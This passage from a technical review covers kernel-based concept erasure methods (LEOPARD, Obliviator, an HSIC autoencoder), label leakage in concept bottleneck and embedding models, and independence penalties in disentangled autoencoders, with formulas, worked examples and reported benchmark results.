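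The three distances that assume normal distributions are less reliable because their formulas use only the mean and variance of each component. If two components are always equal in one group and always opposite in the other, the means and variances can match exactly even though the groups are easy to tell apart. Jeffrey and Fisher–Rao destroyed most of the sentiment information in BERT. Wasserstein did well in the table, but Colombo and colleagues found that with BERT it removed the information completely only when performance on the main task fell sharply. Shrinking the embeddings lowers this distance and may also make them harder for a new classifier to learn from, even though it removes no information.

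During training, the penalty values also better indicated how accurately a new classifier could predict race. Colombo and colleagues saved models at several stages and measured the correlation between each penalty and that accuracy. The correlation was at least 0.78 for most of the five distances, except Jeffrey and Fisher–Rao on the mention task, but it was poor for the discriminator and the learned bound. An epoch of BERT training took only about 4% less time with MMD than with a discriminator.

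### LEOPARD: matching groups with a projection

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, applied MMD to embeddings that were already finished. Their method, LEOPARD, multiplies each embedding $x$ of $d$ numbers by a matrix $P$ that keeps $r$ perpendicular directions and discards the rest:

$$x^{\perp}=Px,\qquad P=BB^\top,\qquad B^\top B=I_r .$$

The $r$ columns of $B$ are the directions to keep. An orthogonal projection cannot stretch or shrink the part it keeps, so it cannot lower MMD merely by changing the scale. It also discards information irreversibly. Training finds $B$ by minimising

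$$\gamma\,\|B^\top B-I_r\|_F^2+\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(p(x^\perp\mid s=i),\;p(x^\perp\mid s=j)\big),$$

where $s$ is the attribute to erase. The first term, with weight $\gamma$, keeps the columns close to perpendicular and of length 1, and the second makes the groups' distributions alike. Because gradient descent satisfies the first condition only approximately, the last step replaces $BB^\top$ with the nearest exact projection.

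Saillenfest and Lemberger found that this procedure handles strong linear differences between groups poorly. A second version therefore starts with LEACE, an existing method that projects the embeddings so that the groups' averages are equal. This linear step removes one dimension for a two-valued attribute, and MMD training then works on the remaining dimensions.

They tested both versions on Bias in Bios, a collection of 399,423 online biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 occupations. The BERT embeddings had 768 dimensions. LEOPARD used the gender labels but not the occupation labels. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

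| Method | Dimensions kept | Gender probe | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE alone | 767 | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| LEOPARD without the linear stage | 150 | 82.1% | 75.5% |
| LEOPARD with the linear stage | 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| LEOPARD with the linear stage | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD with the linear stage | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| FaRM | 759 | 58.8% | 55.6% |
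| KRaM | 593 | 56.4% | 51.4% |

LEACE equalized the averages on real data, but this barely lowered a nonlinear probe's accuracy, as in the U-squared example. However, when MMD training followed this linear stage, the stage cut gender accuracy by a further 26 points. At 150 dimensions, LEOPARD reduced gender accuracy from 99.4% to 55.9% and occupation accuracy from 80.0% to 65.5%.

FaRM and KRaM are rate-distortion methods that train a neural network to spread out the embeddings within each group; KRaM does this with kernels. At similar gender accuracy, both lost much more occupation information than LEOPARD. These results come from Saillenfest and Lemberger's reimplementations, but FaRM's originally published figures, 55.6% for gender and 55.8% for occupation, support the same conclusion.

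By another measure, minimum description length, FaRM and KRaM erased gender better than LEOPARD. This measure counts the bits needed to communicate the gender labels to someone who has the embeddings, including the bits needed to learn how to read them, so a higher count means gender is harder to learn. The count was 237 kilobits for FaRM, 212 for KRaM and 192 for LEOPARD at 150 dimensions. However, the fully trained probe was slightly less accurate on LEOPARD's embeddings than on the other two.

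FaRM and KRaM outperformed LEOPARD on the DIAL tweets. They reduced race accuracy from 88.0% to 53.7%, while sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 73.9%. LEOPARD had to discard all but 15 of 300 dimensions to reduce race accuracy to 57.2%, and sentiment accuracy fell to 70.2%. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to LEOPARD's linear projection. If an attribute's traces are curved or spread across many directions, a linear map can remove them only by discarding those directions. A nonlinear encoder could in principle remove the traces and keep the other information in those directions.

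### Reconstruction plus HSIC

Obliviator trains such an encoder with HSIC. In each round, it lowers the new representation's HSIC with the unwanted attribute and raises its HSIC with the original embedding, the previous round's representation and, if available, the task label. It then solves an eigenvalue problem to find functions of the representation that correlate with the information to be kept but have no covariance with the attribute. These functions are the input to the next round.

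Obliviator penalises every covariance between kernel features of its final output and the attribute, whereas the kernel erasure by Ravfogel and colleagues removed a single direction. In tests on fine-tuned BERT, Obliviator brought the best of several nonlinear probes close to chance on three datasets. The best of the rival methods, which included FaRM, KRaM and an adversarial method, left the probe 12 to 14 points above chance.

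Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use HSIC only for erasure. To preserve everything else, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The encoder $e$ turns an embedding $x$ into a code $z$ of 512 numbers, and the decoder $d$ rebuilds $x$ from $z$ and the concept label $c$. The loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i-d(e(x_i),c_i)\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,C).$$

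The decoder receives the concept separately, so the code does not need to contain it. A user can also give the decoder a different label to change the concept in an embedding while leaving the rest alone.

Their main theorem assumes that each embedding is $X=f(V,C)$, where $V$ is everything other than the concept, $f$ never maps two different pairs to the same embedding, and $V$ and $C$ are independent. If the decoder rebuilds $X$ perfectly and $Z$ is independent of $C$, then

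$$I(X;Z)=H(X\mid C)=H(V).$$

Because $Z$ is computed from $X$, $I(X;Z)$ equals $I(C;Z)+I(X;Z\mid C)$. The first term is zero because $Z$ and $C$ are independent. The second is $H(X\mid C)-H(X\mid Z,C)$, where $H(X\mid Z,C)$ is zero because $Z$ and $C$ determine $X$. So $I(X;Z)=H(X\mid C)$, and no other code computed from $X$ and independent of $C$ can retain more information about $X$.

The theorem guarantees preservation, assuming that erasure succeeds. It does not show that training on a finite sample will achieve erasure or perfect reconstruction. The assumption that $V$ and $C$ are independent is also strong. For "red breast", it would mean that breast colour is unrelated to species, size and habitat.

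Simai and colleagues relaxed this assumption in a simulation. They drew three independent normal variables $V_0$, $V_1$ and $V_2$, and made a concept with four equally common values by dividing the score

$$s=\alpha V_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\varepsilon$$

into quarters, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. At $\alpha=0$ the concept is unrelated to the three variables, and at $\alpha=1$ it is a function of $V_0$. A fixed random network turned the variables and the concept into 16 numbers, on which they trained the autoencoder.

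A probe recovered the concept at about the chance rate of 25% for every $\alpha$. The code preserved $V_1$ and $V_2$ almost perfectly, while information about $V_0$ declined gradually as $\alpha$ increased, with most of it remaining up to $\alpha=0.5$. The method thus removed mostly information that overlapped with the concept. But this was an easy case, with only three variables, one of them related to the concept, and 6,000 training examples. Properties of real photographs or biographies are related in many more ways.

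Simai and colleagues also compared their method with Obliviator on Bias in Bios, using embeddings from four language models. Obliviator has one version that uses occupation labels during erasure and another that does not. The autoencoder never uses them.

| Language model | Gender probe, about | Occupation, autoencoder | Occupation, Obliviator's two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
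| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The autoencoder kept more occupation information in every case. LEOPARD, FaRM and KRaM also did worse than the autoencoder on BERT. On the DIAL tweets, the autoencoder matched the version of Obliviator that uses labels at predicting mentions, and beat it at predicting sentiment when little race information remained. It was also faster, taking about 549 seconds for 500 passes through the BERT biographies, compared with 1,506 seconds for 15 rounds of Obliviator. Simai and colleagues trained every method with five random seeds and reported the run with the best trade-off, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

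### How these penalties fail

Bandwidth is the most important setting of a kernel penalty. Suppose again that all birds of one species have the embedding 0 and all birds of another have the embedding $t$. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=2-2e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2},\qquad \frac{d\,\mathrm{MMD}^2}{dt}=\frac{2t}{\sigma^2}\,e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma=1$, the gradient is 1.2 at $t=1$, so MMD gives the encoder a direction where the exact JS does not. At $t=10$, the gradient falls to about $4\times10^{-21}$. A bandwidth of 10 raises it to 0.12, but then a separation of 0.1 produces a squared MMD of only 0.0001, even though the species are still perfectly distinguishable. LEOPARD therefore sums five Gaussian kernels, with bandwidths from one eighth to twice the typical distance between embeddings. On Bias in Bios at 150 dimensions, one kernel left gender accuracy at 61.8%, five at 55.9% and ten at 55.6%.

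The same formula shows why HSIC and MMD cannot replace mutual information. Multiplying every embedding by 0.01 leaves the information unchanged but brings both penalties close to zero if the bandwidth stays fixed. Simai and colleagues prove that HSIC is not a monotone function of mutual information by taking two pairs of variables with different mutual information and rescaling them until their HSIC is the same. To prevent an encoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking its codes, they give every code a length of 1 before computing HSIC and recalculate the bandwidth for each batch. They also set a minimum bandwidth, because a kernel with a bandwidth near zero treats every code as similar only to itself.

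Obliviator tries to preserve information by raising HSIC, but this favors features that the kernel detects easily, which need not be the most informative ones. The problem matters less for erasure, where the target HSIC is zero. Simai and colleagues attribute their better occupation accuracy to replacing Obliviator's preservation term with reconstruction. The explanation is plausible, but the two methods also differ in their training procedures.

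Kernel penalties often need large batches. On Bias in Bios, with LEOPARD at 150 dimensions, gender prediction accuracy was 55.9% with batches of 8,192 biographies, 59.8% with 2,048 and 63.8% with 512. The smaller batches also preserved more occupation information, so part of the change was weaker erasure. The number of pairwise similarities grows with the square of the batch size. At Simai and colleagues' batch size of 16,384, a table of them has about 268 million entries, so they approximate the kernel with random features. Training with exact kernels gave similar results but took about eight times as long.

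A weak signal is harder for MMD to detect when the embedding has many dimensions. Suppose an embedding consists of independent normal numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and two species differ by 0.5 in the mean of just one of them. The best classifier is right 60% of the time, however many uninformative numbers the embedding has. With the bandwidth set to the typical distance between embeddings, the squared MMD is 0.044 if the embedding has one number and 0.00015 if it has 512. For batches with 64 birds of each species, the random error in the estimate is about 0.009 with one number and 0.0006 with 512. In 512 dimensions, the squared MMD is therefore well below the noise in a single batch. Averaging over many batches reduces the noise, but the task loss can easily outweigh such a small penalty.

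Simai and colleagues found weak dependence between their own codes and race. On new tweets, they compared the HSIC between code and race with its values after shuffling the race labels, and repeated this on 20 separate samples. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test never detected dependence. With 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 samples for the mention task and 10 for sentiment, where chance alone would produce about one. HSIC was still at least 67 times lower than for the original BERT embeddings.

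An unrepresentative sample is a further problem because the penalty removes whatever dependence the sample contains. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* describes a test in which one dialect made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones. Erasing race then reduced sentiment accuracy more than it did in a balanced sample, and the loss grew with the imbalance. A larger batch would not help here, since every batch has the same imbalance.

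## How can a concept be kept from encoding the target label?

Erasing race from tweets reduced sentiment accuracy more when race and sentiment were correlated in the sample. Removing information about the target label from a concept creates a sharper conflict, because a concept is useful only if it predicts the label. For a concept such as "red breast", a penalty must therefore preserve what a red breast itself indicates about the species and remove only the additional information about the species. Some recent methods do this, while others that also aim to reduce leakage penalise something else.

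### How the label gets into a score

Suppose two equally common species both have red breasts, and no other labelled concept separates them. A model could give all these birds a "red breast" score of 0.9. If it instead gives one species 0.9 and the other 0.7, both scores still round to "present", but the label predictor can distinguish the species. With natural logarithms, the average concept loss rises from 0.105 to 0.231, while the label loss can fall from 0.693 almost to zero. Joint training therefore favours the leaky scores, especially when the concept loss has a small weight.

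The label can also be encoded across several scores. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a model that scores "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so the true concepts cannot distinguish them, but a label predictor can do so by comparing the two scores.

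### Early evidence

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage by giving a model only one concept. They used 36,369 knee X-rays, with the severity of osteoarthritis as the target label and ten clinical findings as the concepts. For each finding, they compared a jointly trained model with a predictor that received the finding's true value. The joint model's root mean square error was between 0.44 and 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the predictor. The joint model's concept score must therefore have contained information about severity beyond the finding itself.

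Margeloiu and colleagues suggested training the concept encoder without the target label, so that training would not reward it for encoding the label. But they found that a label predictor trained on such an encoder's scores also had a lower error than one using the true finding for nine of the ten findings, by up to 0.09, and the same error for the tenth.

Mahinpei and colleagues showed that this kind of training does not prevent leakage. In the experiment where they predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 69% accuracy, the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", but the data contained no fours or fives, so the true concept values were always zero. The predicted probabilities still varied. The probability of "four", for example, depends on an image's distance from the boundary between "four" and "not four", which varies with the image's general appearance. Even meaningless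 concepts defined by random boundaries encoded much of the data in this way.

A missing concept makes leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent numbers and labeled each example by whether at least two were positive. They gave a jointly trained model concept labels for only two of the numbers. Predicting the label from the true values of those two concepts gives an AUROC of at most 0.875, but the model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores predicted the sign of the third number with an AUROC of about 0.75.

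Havasi and colleagues also found leakage in the bird data, although the 112 concepts there contain all the information about the species that the photographs do. They compared models that pass scores to the label predictor with models that pass only binary values. An ordinary binary model predicts each concept separately, so it cannot represent that some combinations never occur. Their autoregressive version predicts the concepts in sequence, conditioning each on the earlier ones.

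| What the label predictor receives | All 112 concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, joint training, concept weight 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Scores, joint training, concept weight 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Scores, joint training, concept weight 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Binary values | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Binary values, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With a concept weight of 0.01, the model almost never got every concept right but still identified 82% of the birds. When Havasi and colleagues corrected its concepts, species accuracy fell, and the model made mistakes even when given all the true concepts. The autoregressive model was almost as accurate without passing any scores, and correcting its concepts improved its accuracy. Much of the benefit of leaky scores on these photographs therefore came from correlations between concepts, which a better concept encoder can represent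 explicitly.

### Why the penalty must be conditional

Suppose again that 80% of birds in species A and 20% in species B have red breasts, and that the species are equally common. A score that identifies red breasts perfectly would have a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.278 bits between the two species, and a penalty on marginal dependence would penalize all of it.

To bring the penalty to zero, the encoder must give a score of 1 equally often in both species, for example to half the birds of each. In that case, it must mark 30 red breasts as absent in every 100 birds of species A, and 30 non-red breasts as red in every 100 birds of species B. In this example, no representation that is independent of the species can predict the concept with more than 70% accuracy, even though the encoder can detect breast color perfectly.

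The altered score also leaks information about the species. A red-breasted bird now receives a score of 1 in 62.5% of cases if it belongs to species A, but always if it belongs to species B. Given the true concept, the score carries 0.118 bits about the species, whereas the flawless score carried none. The marginal penalty has therefore created the leakage it was supposed to remove. The encoder could avoid this by treating all red-breasted birds alike, but the rates in the two species would then match only if it treated birds without red breasts the same way too, which would leave the score with no information about whether the breast is red.

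The appropriate target is therefore conditional independence, $I(Z;Y\mid C)=0$. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage in a similar way, as

$$I(Y;\hat C\mid C)=H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid \hat C,C),$$

where $C$ and $\hat C$ stand for all the true and all the predicted concepts together. This definition measures what the scores add to a complete list of true concepts. If the true concepts already determine the species, $H(Y\mid C)$ is zero and so is the leakage, even if the "red breast" score alone identifies every species. Detecting that kind of leakage requires conditioning each representation on its own concept only.

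Conditional independence can make the concept predictions less accurate. Suppose a branch hides the breast, but the encoder can identify the species from the wing. The best estimate of the probability of a red breast is then 0.8 for species A and 0.2 for species B, with an average concept loss of 0.722 bits. An encoder that ignored the species would have to output 0.5, with a loss of 1 bit. Using the species therefore reduces the concept loss, so training can encourage it even without a label loss. But among the red-breasted birds in such photographs, the scores of 0.8 and 0.2 completely identify the species.

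This incentive is strongest in the bird data. After the majority vote, all birds of a species have the same concept labels, so an encoder that recognises the species can predict every concept label, even for concepts the photograph does not show. Havasi and colleagues give the example of belly colour, which is not visible in some photographs.

### Fixing the distribution for each concept value

Several recent methods aim for conditional independence without a discriminator. They choose in advance one distribution for the representation when the concept is present and another for when it is absent. If the representation follows the same distribution for every red-breasted species, it can't be used to tell those species apart.

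Almudévar and colleagues do this in their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model. For each concept, the encoder computes a number $f(x)$ and adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The target distribution $q(z\mid c)$ is normal with the same standard deviation, centred on $g(c)=3$ if the concept is present and $-3$ if it is absent. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which reduces to a squared distance:

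$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,q(z\mid c)\big)=\tfrac12\big(f(x)-g(c)\big)^2 .$$

Training adds this penalty, with a weight $\gamma$, to the usual losses for the concepts and the target label. On average over the data,

$$\mathbb E\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,q(z\mid c)\big)=I(Z;X\mid C)+\mathbb E\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid c)\,\|\,q(z\mid c)\big).$$

The last term cannot be negative, so the penalty is an upper bound on $I(Z;X\mid C)$, the extra information about the photograph. Because the encoder learns about the species only from the photograph, $I(Z;X\mid C)$ is at least as large as the leakage $I(Z;Y\mid C)$, so the penalty is an upper bound on the leakage too. A discriminator gives only a lower bound. If $f(x)$ is 3 for the red-breasted birds of one species and 2.5 for those of an equally common second species, the average penalty is 0.0625 nats, so the leakage among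 these birds is at most about 0.09 bits. This guarantee depends on the noise, because without it the values 3 and 2.5 would identify the species every time.

The bound is tight only if the photograph determines the concept. When the breast is hidden, the squared distance is smallest if $f(x)$ is the average target, which is $0.8\times3-0.2\times3=1.8$ for species A and $-1.8$ for species B. The average penalty is then 2.88. An encoder that ignored the species and output 0 would have a penalty of 4.5, so minimising the penalty increases leakage in this case.

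Almudévar and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets generated from known factors (MPI3D and Shapes3D) and three datasets of photographs. They gave the models only some of the available concepts, then measured how much adding the representation to the true concepts reduced a classifier's uncertainty about task-related properties that had no concept labels. The table compares an ordinary jointly trained model with the new model at a low and a high penalty weight.

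| Data | Leakage: ordinary | Low $\gamma$ | High $\gamma$ | Label accuracy: ordinary | Low $\gamma$ | High $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs in 10 classes) | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
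| AwA2 (50 kinds of animal) | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

On the generated images, the high weight removed all the measured leakage, and label accuracy fell to about the level of models that pass only binary concepts (24.2% and 29.7%). The concepts in these images predict the label poorly, so nearly all of the ordinary model's accuracy had come from leakage. The reductions were much smaller on the photographs. Almudévar and colleagues attribute the remaining leakage to the networks' limited capacity. Concepts that the photographs do not show clearly may also contribute.

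For Shapes3D at the low weight, the 2.5% leakage score covers the colours of the floor and the wall, but not the target label, which is the object's shape. The concepts alone allow about 30% accuracy, so a model that is right every time must still encode the shape in its concept representations. Low leakage about some unlabelled properties is therefore weak evidence that the representations don't encode the label.

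Concept accuracy barely changed, falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on the birds at the high weight. Interventions became more reliable. Correcting several concepts sometimes increased the ordinary model's error, while the new model at low and medium weights gave the best results on CIFAR-10 and the birds. On AwA2, where all the models leaked little, interventions worked about equally well for all of them.

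De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *V-CEM*, apply a similar penalty to concept embeddings. Each concept $j$ has two learned centres, $\mu_j^+$ for when it is present and $\mu_j^-$ for when it is absent. For each photograph the encoder outputs a normal distribution with mean $\hat\mu_j$ and variances $\sigma_{jz}^2$, one for each of the embedding's $m$ numbers. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of this distribution from a normal distribution around the appropriate centre with a variance of 1:

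$$\tfrac12\Big[\|\hat\mu_j-\mu_j\|^2+\sum_{z=1}^m\big(\sigma_{jz}^2-1-\log\sigma_{jz}^2\big)\Big].$$

The user corrects a concept by replacing its whole embedding with the centre. In an ordinary concept embedding model, the corrected embedding still depends on the photograph.

De Santis and colleagues tested how much this matters by mixing random noise into the inputs and correcting the concepts that the models got wrong. Corrections hardly helped the ordinary embedding model, because its embeddings still contained poor information from the noisy input. They helped V-CEM about as much as they helped a concept bottleneck model with plain scores. A larger penalty weight made corrections to V-CEM more effective but reduced its accuracy on clean inputs.

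At the chosen weight of 0.05, V-CEM lost almost no accuracy. On photographs of faces with seven concepts, it was right 64.5% of the time, the same as the ordinary embedding model, compared with 51.0% for the better of two models with plain scores. Concept accuracy was about 83% for all of them. V-CEM's advantage over plain scores would be surprising if its embeddings contained little beyond the seven concepts, so much of the leakage probably remained. De Santis and colleagues measured how tightly the embeddings cluster by concept value (1 is best), but did not measure label leakage. On the faces, this clustering measure rose only from 0.32 to 0.41, compared with over 0.7 for plain scores, although the improvement was larger on other data.

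Vector quantisation, which replaces each computed vector with one from a small fixed set, gives a stricter guarantee. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Benign Leakage in Static Concept Embedding Models* (2026) uses it to learn embeddings that stay the same for every input. If a concept has one vector for "present" and one for "absent", its embedding can carry at most one bit. It can then leak information about the species only through concept errors. For example, if the encoder marks red breasts as absent in 10% of the red-breasted birds of one species and in none of another, equally common species, the embedding reveals 0.052 bits about the species among red-breasted birds. The concept loss penalises such errors heavily but hardly penalises a score of 0.98 instead of 0.99.

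But predictions from fixed embeddings may be worse than those from the full input. The method therefore adds some input information back through a dot product and uses a further penalty to limit how much. Its reported results match or surpass those of the leading methods. However, adding this information removes the one-bit limit, so protection from leakage again depends on how well the penalty works.

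### Penalties with a different target

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, also limit the information in the concept layer, but without conditioning on the true concept. Writing $V$ for the network's internal features and $\hat C$ for the predicted concepts, they maximise

$$I(V;\hat C)+I(\hat C;Y)-\beta\,I(X;\hat C).$$

The last term penalises all information about the photograph, including the concept itself, and the middle term rewards all information about the label, including leakage. In the 0.8/0.2 case, a flawless score has 1 bit of information about the photograph and 0.278 bits about the species. A leaky score that takes a different value for each combination of breast and species has 1.722 bits about the photograph and 1 bit about the species. At $\beta=0.5$, the value Galliamov and colleagues used, the last two terms add up to −0.222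 for the flawless score and 0.139 for the leaky one, so they favour the leaky score. In practice, Galliamov and colleagues train the concepts with an ordinary cross-entropy loss, but a small difference between the scores would hardly change that loss.

They derived two versions of the penalty and added each to several existing models. Both versions raised every model's species accuracy on the birds, but results on AwA2 were mixed. For a jointly trained model with plain scores, accuracy on the birds rose from 70.8% to about 72.7%. Interventions also worked better. Averaged over different numbers of corrected concept groups, the same model's accuracy on the birds rose from 54% to about 65%.

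An impurity score, which measures extra information about other concepts, fell from 4.7 to 2.0 for the same model. It hardly changed for a model that trains the encoder and label predictor separately and passes binary values. These results are good evidence that the penalty reduces the extra information concepts carry about each other, but the score does not measure leakage about the target label.

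It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from compression. Galliamov and colleagues expected their penalty to lower $I(X;\hat C)$, but by their estimates some ordinary concept bottleneck models contained less information about the input than the penalised versions. They suggest that the ordinary models discard useful information and that the penalised ones compress more selectively. Tests of six values of $\beta$ were inconclusive.

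Gradient reversal has a different role again in the Reliability-Enhanced Concept Embedding Model, which Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*. Besides the concept embeddings, their network computes a vector $\hat z$ for everything irrelevant to the concepts, such as the background. The loss for separating the two is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sep}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,s(\mathrm{GRL}(\hat z))\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{HSIC}(\hat z,\tilde C),$$

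where CE is the cross-entropy, $s$ predicts the target label, GRL is the gradient reversal layer and $\tilde C$ contains the concept embeddings. The vector that must not predict the species is thus $\hat z$. Nothing in this loss stops the "red breast" embedding from encoding the species. In fact Cai and colleagues intend it to push information about the label into the concept embeddings, which could increase label leakage.

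Another part of the method, concept mixup, works in the opposite direction. For each concept present in a photograph, it mixes the concept's embedding with the average of that embedding over all inputs with the concept, and trains the model to predict the label from the result. Suppose one number in the "red breast" embedding is 0.9 for one species and 0.7 for another, with an average of 0.8. An equal mixture changes these to 0.85 and 0.75. The two species' embeddings are now closer together, but they become identical only if the average replaces them entirely.

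Compared with an ordinary concept embedding model, the whole method raised accuracy from 79.0% to 79.8% on the birds and from 41.7% to 50.1% on faces. When the bird photographs had different backgrounds from those in training, accuracy rose from about 60% to 64%. These are useful gains in robustness, and the model also responded better to interventions. But Cai and colleagues did not test whether the embeddings carry information about the label beyond what their concepts provide, so the gains are not evidence that label leakage fell.

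### A Jensen–Shannon loss with the opposite aim

A JS loss on concept scores can also make them encode the label more strongly. Wang, Wang and Chiu (2024), in *MCPNet*, used one to build a classifier that learns its own concepts without concept labels. It divides the features in several layers of a network into segments and treats each segment as a concept. For each photograph it computes how strongly every concept is present. In this case the "concept distribution" $D_i$ consists of one photograph's scores over many concepts, and $\bar D^{k}$ is the average of these distributions in class $k$. For a photograph of class $y_i$, the loss is

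$$\mathrm{JS}(D_i,\bar D^{y_i})+\sum_{k\neq y_i}\max\big(\mathrm{margin}-\mathrm{JS}(D_i,\bar D^{k}),\,0\big).$$

The loss pulls the photograph's scores toward the average of its own class and pushes them away from the averages of other classes until the JS divergence reaches the margin. To classify a new photograph, the network chooses the class whose average has the smallest JS divergence from the photograph's scores.

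An independence penalty discourages a large divergence between classes, but MCPNet depends on one. Suppose the distributions over two concepts are (0.9, 0.1) for one class and (0.7, 0.3) for another. The first concept dominates in both classes, yet the JS divergence between the distributions is 0.032 with natural logarithms, above the margin of 0.01 that Wang and colleagues used for two of their three networks. A small difference in the strength of the same concepts is therefore enough to satisfy the loss, and in a model with named concepts this would be label leakage.

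A second penalty keeps the concepts different from one another. For segments $S_i$ and $S_j$ it uses a normalised form of HSIC called centred kernel alignment,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(S_i,S_j)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(S_i,S_j)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(S_i,S_i)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(S_j,S_j)}},$$

averaged over the pairs of segments in a layer. On Caltech101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes, the JS loss alone gave an accuracy of 94.2%, and both losses together gave 93.9%. With the kernel penalty alone, accuracy was only 44.9%. But without the kernel penalty, several segments learned the same concept.

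With the same type of network, MCPNet reached 80.2% accuracy on the birds, compared with 77.9% for an ordinary classifier. On AwA2 it reached 93.9%, one point less than the ordinary classifier. Given five photographs of each animal that was absent from training, it was 73.8% accurate, compared with 60.6% for the ordinary network's features. Scores that strongly reflect the class made a good classifier, but these results do not show that anyone could read the scores as measurements of separate properties.

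### Is some leakage harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage when the labelled concepts are incomplete, and calls it benign if a model can use it without becoming less accurate or responding less well to interventions. The proposed method is to minimise the label loss during training with all concepts set to their true values. The label predictor then has to work with corrected concepts, but it can still use any extra information that survives the correction.

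*Learning to Receive Help* (2023) notes that intervening on a concept embedding replaces it with another vector, which can still carry leaked information to the label predictor. Correcting a single concept score removes the leaked information, so harmful interventions on leaky scores are weak evidence that leakage is also harmful in embeddings.

However, the noise experiment by De Santis and colleagues shows that this benefit can be narrow. The information that survives a correction comes from the photograph, so leakage that is harmless on clean photographs can still make corrections ineffective on noisy ones. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may weaken interventions when the data change and may help models exploit misleading correlations, but considers the second problem common to neural networks in general. It still matters particularly to someone who uses the concepts to check a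 model's reasoning, because a background that identifies the species could affect the prediction through an embedding named "red breast".

Accuracy after interventions also does not show whether people can interpret the scores. A model might respond perfectly to corrections while its uncorrected "red breast" scores still mislead anyone who uses them to compare two birds.

If the missing information is useful, a model can instead carry it in a separate residual channel. Havasi and colleagues tried this with binary concepts and only some of the concept groups. The extra channel closed the accuracy gap with a leaky jointly trained model, and interventions remained effective. On the bird data, however, interventions worked less well when the model had only one or two concept groups.

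## How can concepts be kept apart from each other and from unnamed information?

Ordinary training does not prevent a residual channel from copying the named concepts, so correcting a concept may have little effect. Several groups therefore penalise dependence between the named and unnamed parts of a representation. In tests on images, penalising mutual information made models rely on their concepts much more than penalising correlation did. These penalties grew out of attempts to separate factors without labels, which showed that independence alone achieves little.

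### Independent factors without labels

A variational autoencoder compresses an image $x$ into a short, noisy code $z$ and rebuilds the image from the code. Researchers hoped that if training made the numbers in the code independent, each would come to represent one factor, such as an object's size or position. The standard loss already includes a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the codes for each image, $q(z\mid x)$, and a fixed distribution $p(z)$ with independent parts. Averaged over images, this divergence splits into three terms:

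$$I(X;Z)+\mathrm{TC}(Z)+\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

The first term is the information in the code about the image, the second is the total correlation, and the third compares each number's distribution with its target.

An earlier method, β-VAE, gave the whole sum a larger weight. This encouraged independence but also penalised information about the image, so the reconstructions became less accurate. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) introduced FactorVAE, which adds a penalty on the total correlation alone. It estimates the total correlation with a discriminator that distinguishes real codes from codes whose numbers come from different images. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced β-TCVAE, which increases the weight of the total correlation only and estimates it from the codes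 in each batch, without a discriminator.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) replied in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They proved that independence cannot identify the true factors without supervision or further assumptions. Suppose an object's size $a$ and brightness $b$ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. A network could represent them as $z_1=a$ and $z_2=b$, or as

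$$z_1=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

The two numbers in the second pair are also independent and standard normal, so their total correlation is zero. A decoder can recover $a$ and $b$ from them and produce the same images. The images alone therefore cannot show which pair is right, even though each number in the second pair mixes size with brightness.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random starting point and the settings often mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels.

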